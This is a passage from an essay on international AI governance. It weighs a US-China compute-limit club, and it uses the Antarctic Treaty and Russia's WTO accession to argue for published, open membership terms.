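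The other hybrid would begin with only a few governments. The United States and China together hold about 82 percent of the world's AI compute, so a limit that both observed would cover most of the danger. They have at least begun to talk, and Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A two-country agreement also conflicts less with the US government's dislike of global governance than a treaty open to every country from the start.

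Barrett's categories suggest that such a club could work only if it kept outsiders from exceeding the ceiling, which more countries would become able to do as chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. The founders could refuse them chips, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but that would give them a reason to develop their own supply. Offering them attractive terms of membership would work better in the long term.

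The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows how membership rules can keep control with the founders. Twelve countries negotiated it, and any UN member may join. But a new member gets a vote only by doing substantial research in Antarctica, which is expensive, and about half of the members still have no vote. If an AI club gave votes only to countries with a frontier developer, it would permanently deny a vote to nearly all countries, since the global limit would stop new developers from reaching the frontier.

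It would be fairer to judge countries by what they promise than by what they own. Any government that accepted the limit, registered its large clusters and admitted inspectors would get advanced chips, a guaranteed inference quota and a vote on when to raise the limit. Kenya could meet those terms as easily as Germany. The founders would have to publish the terms in the original treaty and give up the power to add to them later, because members who negotiate with each applicant separately can keep adding demands. When Russia applied to join the world trade system in 1993, each existing member could make demands, and Russia was admitted 19 years later.
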